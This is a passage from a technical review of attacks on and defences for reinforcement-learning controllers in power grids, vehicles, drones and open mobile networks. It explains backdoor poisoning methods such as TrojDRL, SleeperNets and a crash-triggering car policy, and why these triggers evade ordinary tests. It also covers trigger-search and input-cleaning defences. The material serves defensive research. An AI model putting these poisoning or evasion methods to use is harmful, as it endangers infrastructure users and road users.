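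To counter this, the defenders saved copies of the policy during retraining, kept eight that behaved differently from one another, and switched between them. The combined rate recovered to more than 5. Collecting the eight policies took 1.45 million time slots, while the jammer had trained for 20,000. If a slot lasts 20 milliseconds, that is about eight hours for the defenders and seven minutes for the jammer.

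*Malicious Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2025) also reports that both jamming and white-box changes to the inputs disrupted learned channel access for IoT devices in simulation. Other studies concern *network slicing*, in which a mobile network divides its radio capacity among kinds of traffic, such as video and sensor data. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) measured how long a learned slicing controller took to recover after jamming stopped. Recovery takes time because the controller has learned from jammed transmissions and must relearn. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) found that limited jamming caused severe breaches of the promised service and that performance again took time to return to normal.

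### False delays from stolen identities

Attackers can target the learning signal even more directly when users supply it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles*, Talpur and Gurusamy (2021) studied a controller that decides which of six roadside base stations should host services for passing vehicles. Hosting a service nearby keeps its delay short, so services have to move as the traffic does. The simulation used the recorded journeys of 500 San Francisco taxis. It included eight services, each with a maximum permitted delay between 14 and 28 milliseconds.

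The controller learns from the average delay that vehicles report. The attacker steals the identities of real vehicles and reports false delays of 3 to 9 milliseconds. Suppose ten vehicles each experience a delay of 20 milliseconds on a service with a limit of 14. If the attacker reports 5 milliseconds for five of them, the average falls to 12.5, which is below the limit, so the controller leaves the service where it is.

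The controller rearranged the services 87 times in a run without an attack, but only once or twice when the attacker had compromised half the vehicles. Delays for the affected vehicles rose by up to 30% for some services when the attacker chose victims at random, and by up to 90% when the attacker concentrated on users of four particular services.

Half the vehicles in a city is a lot to compromise. The attack also assumes that the real owners of the stolen identities are temporarily shut out of the network, so they can't contradict the false reports. As with the traffic signals, the false reports could also cause errors in a conventional rule that relied on them.

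### Control apps in open mobile networks

Mobile networks are the only domain in this section where researchers have tested attacks on real radio equipment. An *Open Radio Access Network* (O-RAN) lets an operator build base stations from different suppliers' parts, connected through standard interfaces. Software controllers collect data about the network and adjust it. An *xApp* is a control application, often from a third party, that runs on the faster of these controllers and makes decisions every 10 milliseconds to one second. Applications for slower decisions are called *rApps*.

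Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a small working network of this kind. When their xApp detected jamming, the base station switched to a more robust but slower way of encoding data. The attack targeted a classifier, not a DRL policy, so the study is better evidence about the route into the network than about learned control.

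The attacker was a second, malicious xApp that had the classifier's weights and could write to the database all the xApps shared. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the attack cut accuracy from 98% to zero for a version of the classifier that took images of the radio signal as input, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for one that used a few performance figures. The base station then failed to react to an active jammer, so data rates fell and errors rose.

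The simple FGSM attack hurt the network slightly more than five-step PGD, probably because PGD's slower calculation often finished too late to alter the newest data. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) avoided this delay in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* by calculating one fixed perturbation in advance and adding it to every input. They calculated it using an imitation trained on the xApp's inputs and outputs, so they didn't need the xApp's weights. With their most effective imitation and a perturbation budget of 0.1, perturbations tailored to each input cut accuracy to 22%, while the fixed one cut it only to 90%. The fixed perturbation needed a budget of 0.5 to cut accuracy to 36%.

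Chiejina and colleagues restored accuracy to 96% or more with *distillation*, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first. Gajjar and colleagues report that their attack also works against distillation and adversarial training, so distillation seems to offer less protection than the earlier result suggested.

*Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) provides the best evidence on an xApp trained with reinforcement learning. The xApp manages which cells users connect to. An attacker with access to the software could cut the coverage rate by up to 50% by altering the xApp's data, while an attacker limited to the radio signal could cut it by up to 25%. Robust training improved results by about 15% over undefended models.

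Attackers need some effort to get a malicious xApp inside, because xApps need certificates and permission to reach the database. But Gajjar and colleagues point out that operators may grant write access too freely and that most controllers do not monitor an app's behaviour after installation. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) also describes a growing market in pretrained policies that could contain backdoors, so operators may install a compromised policy themselves.

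### Hours, milliseconds and small processors

The CityLearn battery controller makes one decision an hour, and a single wong decision does almost no harm. The harm comes from repeating the mistake for months, which gives a defender many chances to notice. A transmission grid leaves less time to respond. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, cutting a single line led to a blackout soon after the sixth step, about half an hour later. An operator might still intervene in that time. Nobody can intervene by hand in a radio that makes a new decision every few milliseconds, so its defence has to be automatic.

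A blackout lasts until someone restores the grid, but much of the harm from jamming ends soon after the jammer stops, unless the controller has been learning during the attack.

Limited computing power affects some defences much more than others. Adversarial training takes place before installation and doesn't enlarge the network, so a cheap device can run the hardened version as fast as the original. Responding to an attack in progress is harder. In the eight-policy defence, a central unit did the initial retraining and sent copies to the radios, but Wang and colleagues (2021) don't say how those copies would get through if the jammer also blocked that link. The defence that imitates the jammer needs a second network in addition to the policy, which may be too much for a battery-powered sensor.

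Even a well-equipped server has to finish its checks in the time available. In Chiejina and colleagues' network, the version that used signal images took 546 milliseconds from collecting data to acting on it, over half of the one-second limit. The version that used performance figures took 56 milliseconds, of which its neural network needed just over 2, leaving far more time for additional checks. A home battery controller has an hour between decisions, so even the cheapest processor can compare each reading with the last, but a household usually has no one to investigate an alarm.

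## Can a controller be corrupted before it is installed?

Most of the attacks described so far mislead a controller that learned from data no one had tampered with. An attacker who can interfere with training can choose in advance how the controller will misbehave, and may never need to falsify a reading afterwards.

### Corrupting what the controller learns

The reward is the most direct target. Suppose the Cologne junction's controller kept learning after installation. Its reward includes the fall in total queue length, divided by 40. An attacker could report twenty false vehicles on one approach and remove them only after that approach gets a green light, which adds 0.5 to the reward for that decision. The false vehicles lower the reward by 0.5 when they appear, but that penalty falls on an earlier decision. Ten seconds of green clears only a few real vehicles per lane, so the controller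 could learn that serving this approach earns an unusually high reward. Anyone who can send false reports to a device that learns in the field could try this. If the learning happens before installation, the attacker needs access to the simulator or logs that produce the reward.

An attacker can also change a controller's actions during training. Luo, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their attacker sits between the controller and the equipment and wants the controller to learn a particular target policy. If the controller's command is close to what the target policy would do, the attacker lets it through. Otherwise, the attacker substitutes the most harmful command available. The swap is hidden from the controller, so it learns to associate bad results with any command that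 isn't close to the target policy's.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the learning algorithm, because a tree search can estimate the most harmful command from the observed states, actions and rewards. In simple simulations of a slider on a rail and a vehicle on a plane, 98.6 to 99.5% of the actions of the PPO and TD3 policies fell within the attacker's tolerance. DDPG was less affected in the vehicle task, at 71 to 73%. The attack requires write access to the actuators of a training rig, or control of a simulator that several developers share. The resulting policy misbehaves all the time, so comparing it with one trained without interference could expose it.

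Attackers can also corrupt stored training data. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun et al., 2025) describes an attack that inserts a chosen signal into past observations and replaces the actions that earned high returns with a harmful one. The network then learns that the harmful action earned those returns. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments and barely affected normal performance.

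The inserted signal is the *trigger* for a backdoor. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, plant one by altering rewards. An older attack called TrojDRL shows how that can work. In the version that *ORAN-DEFEND* uses, the learner receives

- the honest reward plus b, if the trigger is present and the policy takes the harmful action
- the honest reward minus b, if the trigger is present and it does anything else
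- the honest reward minus c for the harmful action, if the trigger is absent

The third rule discourages the policy from revealing the backdoor during normal operation.

A supplier of trained models is best placed to corrupt a controller before it is installed, since it controls the rewards, the data and the finished weights. But an honest supplier can also deliver a backdoored policy. Developers often train a controller alongside third-party policies, such as those that drive the other cars in a simulation. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes how such a policy can plant a backdoor just by how it behaves during training. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the controller's return by 80%. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues show that an attacker can also corrupt one component of the training software, or edit the weights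 after training.

### A car that crashes on cue

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), an early study of a physical controller, used ordinary driving as the trigger. When people drive around a ring road, small differences in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. One automated car can smooth out these waves. In the simulation, a DDPG policy controlling one car on a 230-metre ring removed the waves in about 50 seconds, after which the traffic moved at about 3.8 metres per second with gaps of about 5 metres.

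The attacker is a supplier who retrains this policy on 80,000 clean examples and 800 malicious ones. Each malicious example pairs an unsuitable acceleration with a particular combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. An accomplice driving the car ahead can then trigger the backdoor just by slowing down at the right moment, even though the sensors report everything correctly.

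Wang and colleagues planted one backdoor to cause a rear-end crash, for which the driver behind usually gets the blame, and another to bring back the traffic waves. These are the readings that set them off in two of the runs:

| Aim | Own speed (m/s) | Speed of car ahead (m/s) | Distance (m) | Clean policy | Backdoored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3.99 | 2.23 | 2.17 | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.78 m/s² |
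| Congestion | 3.99 | 3.64 | 13.45 | Accelerates at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² |

In the first case, the car hit the one ahead a second later. Wang and colleagues repeated the crash attack with 20 starting conditions, and it worked every time. In the second case, stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds. Without a trigger, the policy with the crash backdoor still smoothed the traffic, and its average total reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean policy.

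A backdoor in an image classifier often responds to a visible mark, such as a coloured patch or a pair of sunglasses. An inspector can notice the mark, cover it, or search for a small patch that changes the classifier's output for every image. The car's trigger has no separate part to find or remove, because each of its three values is normal and the policy needs all three to drive.

Even the combination is not especially rare. Wang and colleagues measured how unusual it was with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the readings normally vary together:

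d(x) = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) )

Here x is the set of readings, m is their average in honest data, and Σ is their covariance matrix. In the honest data, 99% of samples had a distance below 26.98. The centre of the congestion trigger had a distance of 15.48 and the centre of the crash trigger had a distance of 8.8, so a filter with its cutoff at 26.98 would pass both.

Two methods for finding poisoned training data also failed. One looked for outliers in the network's internal representation, and the other checked whether its internal activity split into two groups. Both were applied to data that included the malicious examples, which a buyer who receives only the finished policy would not have.

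The simulated crashes happened at low speed, about 14 kilometres per hour in the run above, and the car had no separate emergency brake. One might well prevent such crashes, because it would respond to the shrinking gap whatever the policy commanded. It would help less against the congestion attack, where the harmful action is braking.

### Poisoned apps for mobile networks

Operators of open mobile networks can buy ready-trained control apps (xApps), which gives suppliers a natural route into those networks. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in an xApp that used PPO to divide a base station's 50 blocks of radio capacity among three groups of users. The trigger was supposed to make the xApp give mobile broadband users only 3 blocks, although they needed the most capacity.

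Success depended heavily on the poisoning method. TrojDRL, which changes the reward by a fixed amount, succeeded less than 5% of the time in every configuration. SleeperNets, a newer method that adjusts rewards with hindsight after a training episode ends, succeeded up to 90% of the time. Lacava and colleagues also ran poisoned xApps on a live network in Colosseum, a large radio emulator with real hardware, and user throughput fell by 87% on average.

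Unlike the accomplice on the ring road, this attacker has to falsify data to trigger the backdoor. Besides the poisoned app, the attacker therefore needs access to the link between the base station and the controller, or to the database that the apps share.

Lacava and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One set the amount of waiting data, the throughput and the packet count to −1, −2 and −3, which are impossible values that the simplest input check would reject. The other reported 19 connected users and a value of 15 for the phones' spare transmission power. Both are within the normal range, so a check on minimum and maximum values would accept them. Neither value occurred in the training data, where the number of users ran from 1 to 20 but skipped 19, and the power figure was always 0 or 31. A check against previously seen values would catch this trigger, though it might also raise false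 alarms as the network changes.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A performance test measures how the policy behaves only in the conditions the tester produces. For the car, such a test would have shown a 0.2% difference in reward, too small to raise suspicion.

Robustness tests that add small perturbations can also miss a backdoor, but for a different reason. In smooth traffic on the ring, both cars travel at about 3.8 metres per second with a 5-metre gap. To reach the crash trigger, the speed of the car ahead has to fall by about 1.6 metres per second and the gap has to shrink by almost 3 metres. A test that changes each reading by at most 0.5 would not reach the trigger unless the test drive itself passed close to it. The xApp's power figure likewise has to move about halfway across its range. A policy can therefore be very stable around every normal observation and still contain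 a backdoor.

Searching for a trigger with random behaviour is not much better. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) built backdoored policies for simulated humanoid robots that compete to reach a goal. The trigger was a sequence of movements by the opponent. A search using random movements for up to 1,000 episodes found a working trigger only 3% of the time.

### Searching for the trigger

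Plan2Cleanse replaces the random movements with a planned search. It treats everything that another party can do, such as an opponent's movements or a phone's signals, as moves in a game against the policy, and looks for the sequence of moves a₁, …, a_T that does the most damage:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹·(−rₜ)

Here rₜ is the policy's reward. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible sequences by running them in a simulator. At each point it tries either a random move or one from the region closest to the most damaging move so far. A move's value is its immediate damage plus the discounted value of the worst outcome that can follow, so a first step that looks harmless can still score highly if it leads to a failure. The software then replays the best candidates to confirm that they work.

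The table compares this with random search and with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second policy to look for triggers. It gives the share of searches, each with up to 1,000 episodes, that found at least one working trigger:

| Backdoored controller | Random | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
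| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

It reported no triggers in clean policies. But in the last row more than a quarter of the searches found nothing, so one unsuccessful search does not prove that a policy is clean. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search with different random starts.

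The second half of Plan2Cleanse works while the controller is running. If another party's move falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous, the software simulates several short futures from the current state. Each starts with the policy's action plus random noise, and after a few steps continues with the policy alone. The software then takes the first action of the future with the highest return. Otherwise, the policy acts unchanged.

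In the mobile network, Plan2Cleanse restored the average data rate to above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the 12.1 of a clean controller. The humanoid's win rate rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean policy's 47.0%, so some of that gain must come from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor. For the four-legged robot, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, while PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy, reached 40.3%.

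Correcting each action took 2,000 simulated steps for the robots and 50 for the network. The network's correction took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. xApps operate on timescales from 10 milliseconds to a second, so this is fast enough for all but the fastest end of that range, though a cheap IoT device would take much longer.

Plan2Cleanse works without the policy's weights or any clean data, but it needs a simulator that reproduces the consequences of each action. If the simulator comes from the same supplier as the policy, a malicious supplier could leave out the conditions that trigger the backdoor. The defender also has to know what an outsider can control and needs a score that reflects the harm. For the ring road, the search would have to include the speed of the car ahead. For the xApp, a score based on total traffic might hardly change if the policy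 starved one group of users and served the others well. The run-time protection covers only triggers that the search has found.

### Cleaning the inputs

*ORAN-DEFEND* needs clean data instead of a simulator, and it does not have to find the trigger beforehand. A network's measurements tend to rise and fall together. The tested xApp receives eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, but in normal operation most of their variation follows a few patterns. *ORAN-DEFEND* finds these patterns with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to extract the main directions of variation from data, and keeps the 20 strongest, which together form the *safe subspace*.

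If m is the average clean input and the columns of U are the 20 directions, the software replaces each input s with

ŝ = m + U·Uᵀ·(s − m)

and passes ŝ to the policy. This removes every part of the input that does not fit the usual patterns. If the removed part, s − ŝ, is larger than it was for 99% of the clean data, the software also raises an alarm.

To see where this works, suppose two measurements always move together, so that the only normal direction is (1, 1), and both average zero. The untampered input is (3, 3).

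| Trigger added | Input received | Input after cleaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | Trigger removed |
| (2, 0) | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | Part of it remains |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Untouched, and no alarm |

In the main experiment, the triggers lay entirely outside the safe subspace because the researchers had constructed them that way. Cleaning then restored all of the lost return for four different backdoor attacks. When the triggers instead altered the measurements freely, the outcome depended on how much of the trigger lay outside the subspace, which the second column gives as a share of the trigger's length:

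| Attack that planted the backdoor | Share of trigger outside | Loss recovered by projection | Loss recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The alarm did little better than guessing for the last three. An attacker who knows about the defence would presumably choose a trigger that follows normal patterns, as the driver on the ring road does.

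The autoencoder in the last column is a neural network that learned to reconstruct normal inputs, so it can represent nonlinear patterns. It did much better, but nobody tested it against a trigger designed to evade it. The tests also used recorded measurements and a policy with only two actions, compared with 21 for the xApp that Lacava and colleagues poisoned.

Projection takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision, which even a small processor can manage. Getting clean reference data is harder. When 10% of the reference data was contaminated, recovery from the freely chosen BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction had become one of the normal patterns. An operator would therefore have to record the reference data somewhere an attacker cannot reach, such as an isolated test cell.

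## How well does adversarial training protect a controller?

Searching for triggers and cleaning inputs help when someone has corrupted a controller, but even a controller trained on uncorrupted data can react badly to false readings. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the controller while it learns. In simulations, this helps a great deal against attacks like those used in training. Results against other attacks are mixed, and in one drone study several hardened controllers did worse than an undefended one.

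### Training against an opponent

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest return. Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best against the opponent that hurts it most:

maximise over π [ minimise over ν J(π, ν) ]

Here π is the controller's policy, ν is the adversary's, and J is the controller's return when the two meet. Suppose there are only three possible controllers and two possible attacks, with these returns:

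| Controller | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Specialist | 95 | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious | 85 | 70 | 65 |

Ordinary training produces Fast. Training against attack A alone produces Specialist, which looks robust with a score of 80 under that attack but scores only 20 under attack B. The min-max objective selects Cautious because its lowest score, 65, is higher than the lowest score of either other controller.

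Nobody can fill in such a table for real networks, so the two sides take turns responding to each other. If the controller starts as Fast, the adversary chooses A, the controller moves to Specialist, the adversary moves to B, and the controller moves to Cautious. Neither side can then gain by changing. But if Cautious earned 55 under attack B instead of 65, the controller would go back to Fast, the adversary would go back to A, and the cycle would never end. Real training changes both networks in small steps, which makes the changes less abrupt but doesn't guarantee that the process settles.

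Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made this practical for deep networks. They were worried about inaccurate simulators, not hackers. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may fall on ice, and they treated such differences as extra forces acting on the robot. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs for the worst disturbance. Their adversary was a second neural network that pushed a simulated robot at chosen points, such as its feet. Training went as follows:

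1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulator with both networks acting, and adjust the controller to raise its return.
3. Hold the controller fixed, run the simulator again, and adjust the adversary to lower that return.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the results stop improving.

The adversary learned attacks that made intuitive sense. For example, when a cart balancing a pole was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. Pushing it the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down to recover.

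The same loop works for false readings if the adversary outputs a changed observation instead of a force. A simpler version uses FGSM or PGD, instead of a second network, to compute new attacks on the current policy during training.

### Keeping voltages in range

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* applies the simpler version to a simulated local electricity network with 20 solar installations and 123 buses (the points where lines, loads and generators connect). The controller sets the solar inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. It is a double DQN, which is less prone than DQN to overestimating action values. Its reward penalises voltages away from their target, power lost in the lines, and frequent switching.

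Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its intended value, called "per unit", and the permitted range here is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. The attacker can change every voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit but cannot alter the other inputs, which are the batteries' charge and the previous device settings.

Training ran for 9,000 simulated days. For the first 1,000 there was no attack, so that the controller could learn the basics. After that, training used an attack about half the time. DQN learns from stored records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the attack replaced the next state s′ with a falsified version ŝ′. The controller then adjusted its estimate Q(s, a) towards

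r + γ·max Q(ŝ′, a′), taken over the possible next actions a′

so it learned to value actions by what would follow if the next readings were false. The researchers trained one controller on FGSM, one on PGD and one without attacks, then tested each for 50 simulated days. A violation is one bus outside the band for one hour:

| Controller | Reward, no attack | Reward, FGSM | Reward, PGD | Violations, FGSM | Violations, PGD |
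|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained on FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| Trained on PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM lowered the undefended controller's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations. The reward also includes line losses and switching, so it is a poor measure of which attack is more dangerous. PGD also made smaller changes, altering 44% of the readings it attacked by the maximum allowed amount, compared with 92% for FGSM.

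Zero violations under both attacks is impressive, but it may not reflect robustness alone. The undefended controller had 650 violations even without an attack. It also learned more slowly than the others and finished training with the lowest reward, so part of the gap may come from its being a weaker controller overall. The study suggests that attacks during training helped the other two explore more situations. Training a controller with random noise might have given some of the same benefit and would have been a useful comparison.

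The attacker can shift a voltage reading by up to 0.1, twice the permitted deviation of 0.05. A bus at 0.91 and a bus at 1.09 can therefore both be made to read 1.00. A controller can't determine from that reading alone whether to raise or lower the voltage, yet the hardened controller avoided every violation. It may have learned to rely on the inputs that the attacker couldn't alter, and on settings that suit most of the simulated days, which all came from 15 load patterns scaled up or down by at most 20%. Training a controller without voltage readings would show how much it needs them.

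Or PGD may have missed the most harmful readings. The test attacks had the same settings as the training attacks, and both target one decision at a time. The study reports no test with a learned adversary, which could plan over a whole day, for instance by getting the controller to empty its batteries before the evening peak. Without such a test, the study shows only that FGSM and PGD caused no violations.

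### Adversaries that aim for collisions

The min-max objective defines a *zero-sum* game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the controller loses. Training this way can teach a car to resist the wrong attacks, because the adversary may gain more by stopping the car than by crashing it. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the car's reward at each step is its speed divided by 15 metres per second, minus 1 if it crashes. A car travelling at 12 metres per second earns 0.8 per step, so an adversary that makes it stand still for two steps reduces its reward by 1.6, more than the penalty for a crash.

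Fan and colleagues therefore gave the adversary its own reward, 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. This makes the game *general-sum*, because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. They also penalised the car for choosing actions that the adversary's network rated as likely to cause a crash, and for acting differently on false readings than on true ones. The test was a left turn across traffic in a simulator. The table gives the percentage of successful turns for each perturbation budget:

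| Controller | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, undefended | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| DARRL, an earlier adversarially trained controller | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| Trained against the general-sum adversary | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

The new method beat DARRL by 19 percentage points at the largest budget (the paper's "27.9%" is the relative gain), but it was no better than the undefended controller at the smallest budget.

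In the last two columns, the controller's success rate is higher at an attack budget of 0.05 (87.2%) than at 0.03 (74.5%). This is odd because an attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can, so a true worst-case attack should do at least as much damage. If both attacks were run against the same trained controller, its worst-case success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5%, and the attack that produced the 87.2% was weaker than the budget allowed.

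The attacks in that study could continue throughout the turn. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limited the adversary to five of the 30 possible steps, so it had to learn when to strike. Rare attacks leave few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore stored the attacked moments separately and drew half of every training batch from them. The next table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision, along with the average speed:

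| Controller | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Speed, no attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC with a safety limit | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
| Trained on sparse attacks | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

Adversarial training protects the controller well up to a budget of 0.05, but the collision rate rises from 4% at that budget to 39% at 0.07. If the software divides distances by the cars' 200-metre sensing range, these budgets permit errors of 10 and 14 metres. An engineer who tested only the smaller error would not detect the rise in collisions.

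Wei and colleagues also removed the limit on the number of attacks. Their controller collided about 27% less often than a version trained under constant attack, but its success rate was about 6.5% lower. More of its drives must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor crossing the junction. That is better than a collision, though a car stuck in a junction is also a problem.

Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of drives in the 2025 study and 18.3% in the 2026 study. The two studies used the same turn, simulator and default traffic density, and shared several researchers, so presumably the training runs differed. In any such comparison, a new method's lead over a rival therefore depends partly on how well the researchers trained the rival.

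### Adjusting the strength of the attack

A controller learns nothing from a training attack that is too weak, but if the attack is too strong, the controller may fail whatever it does and never discover what would have worked. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by raising the attack's strength over time or by fitting it to the situation.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) used the first approach in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, with a simulated drone that flies to a goal past moving obstacles. They started with a DDPG controller already trained against an adversary that partly controlled its actions. They then attacked its observations with PGD, raising the attack budget from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

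At each stage they tried to keep the critic's estimates of Q from drifting. They measured its *temporal-difference error*, the gap between its estimate now and the estimate one step later:

r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Training kept the spread of these errors close to that of the previous stage. The software compares two sets of errors by sorting both and averaging the differences. For example, errors of 1, 2 and 4 in one stage and 2, 2 and 5 in the next differ by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Training is designed to reduce this average. Raising the attack strength in larger steps of 1 or 2 produced worse controllers.

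The test attack, a false satellite position with a constant error, differed from the one used in training. The adapted drone reached its goal within 500 steps in 99 to 100% of flights. The best of the rival robust controllers did so in 20 to 24%, which was worse than the undefended controller. Hardening a controller against one kind of disturbance can therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

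The 99% is the share of flights that reached the goal in time, not the share without a collision. Panda and colleagues kept the controller from the stage with a budget of 4 after comparing conflicts with obstacles. The comparison they report took place under spoofing, so the method had probably had some exposure to this kind of attack. They leave tests with independently trained controllers to future work. A subtler attack shifted the drone's reported position away from nearby obstacles to make them seem farther off. Most of the controllers still reached the goal under this attack, and the adapted drone's advantage was a flight up to 22% shorter than that of the best competing robust controller.

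*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* takes the second route and fits the attack to the situation. Its example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, a robot can recover from very bad readings, but on the bridge the same readings make crossing impossible, and a robot that always falls learns nothing about crossing. The attack must therefore leave a fraction α of the endangered return within reach:

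return still achievable ≥ worst case + α·(return with no attack − worst case)

Suppose a controller can achieve a return of 100 in a given situation without an attack and 20 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6, an attack must still allow a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A separate network estimates the return for 40 attack strengths, and the software finds the strongest one that meets this condition. It then picks a strength at random, usually below that limit, so that the network also gets data on other strengths.

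On a simulated running robot, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Controllers trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but worse at others. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the adaptive method generally earned higher returns, both with and without an attack. At a few test strengths, a controller trained at a fixed strength did slightly better than the adaptive one. These results come from one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the test attacks were random or gradient-based and did not include a learned adversary.

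### A new adversary against a finished controller

A fair test requires freezing the hardened controller and training a new adversary against it. Testing with the old adversary only shows how well the controller handles an attack it has already trained against, as with Specialist's score of 80 under attack A in the first table.

Pinto and colleagues ran a fair test of adversarial training. For each simulated robot, they trained 50 controllers with their method and 50 without, then froze the controllers and trained new adversaries against them. The controllers trained with their method earned higher returns, which is good evidence that they had not merely learned to resist one opponent. But the new adversaries pushed the robots in the same places as the old ones, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

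Few other studies have tested adversarial training this thoroughly. The grid controller that survived almost 28 hours instead of four faced the same fixed adversary it had trained with. The two driving studies alternate between training the car and training the adversary, which is better than using a fixed opponent, but neither describes training a new adversary from scratch against the finished car. There is therefore still little evidence of how durable the protection from adversarial training is for physical controllers.

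### What the protection costs

A controller trained for the worst case should perform worse when nobody attacks. Without an attack, Wei and colleagues' car drove 15% slower than the undefended PPO car, and neither crashed. The hardened battery controller in CityLearn also used more electricity in normal operation.

Other studies found little or no loss of normal performance. The voltage controller's normal reward improved from −7.11 to −6.73. In Pinto and colleagues' tests without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained controller beat the best ordinary one by 7 to 8% on two robots and trailed by about 1% on two others. A plausible explanation is that training under attack corrects poor habits left by ordinary training. The voltage controller had 650 violations to fix, whereas the PPO car already finished every turn safely and could only lose speed. If so, the gains in normal performance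 would shrink as ordinary training improves.

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large adversarial forces can also make training unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. This is why the voltage controller first trained for 1,000 days without attacks. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the two controllers trained under constant attack drove too aggressively even when nobody attacked them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of undisturbed driving during training.

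Adversarial training also adds computing time. Each PGD attack in the voltage study takes 20 gradient calculations, and each attack in the driving studies takes 50. The drone's adaptation took 2.35 hours on a workstation, on top of its original training. The running robot needed 30 million further steps after 20 million steps of ordinary training. All of this happens before installation, so it is practical for one large plant. But the computation must be repeated with every retraining, which adds up for thousands of buildings that each need their own controller, or for a network whose equipment keeps changing.

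### Ordinary changes in the input

Bad inputs can also arise without an attacker. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested controllers for Atari video games with simple changes to the picture: different brightness and contrast, blur, a slight rotation or tilt, compression artefacts, or a shift of a pixel or two. Making these changes requires no knowledge of the policy.

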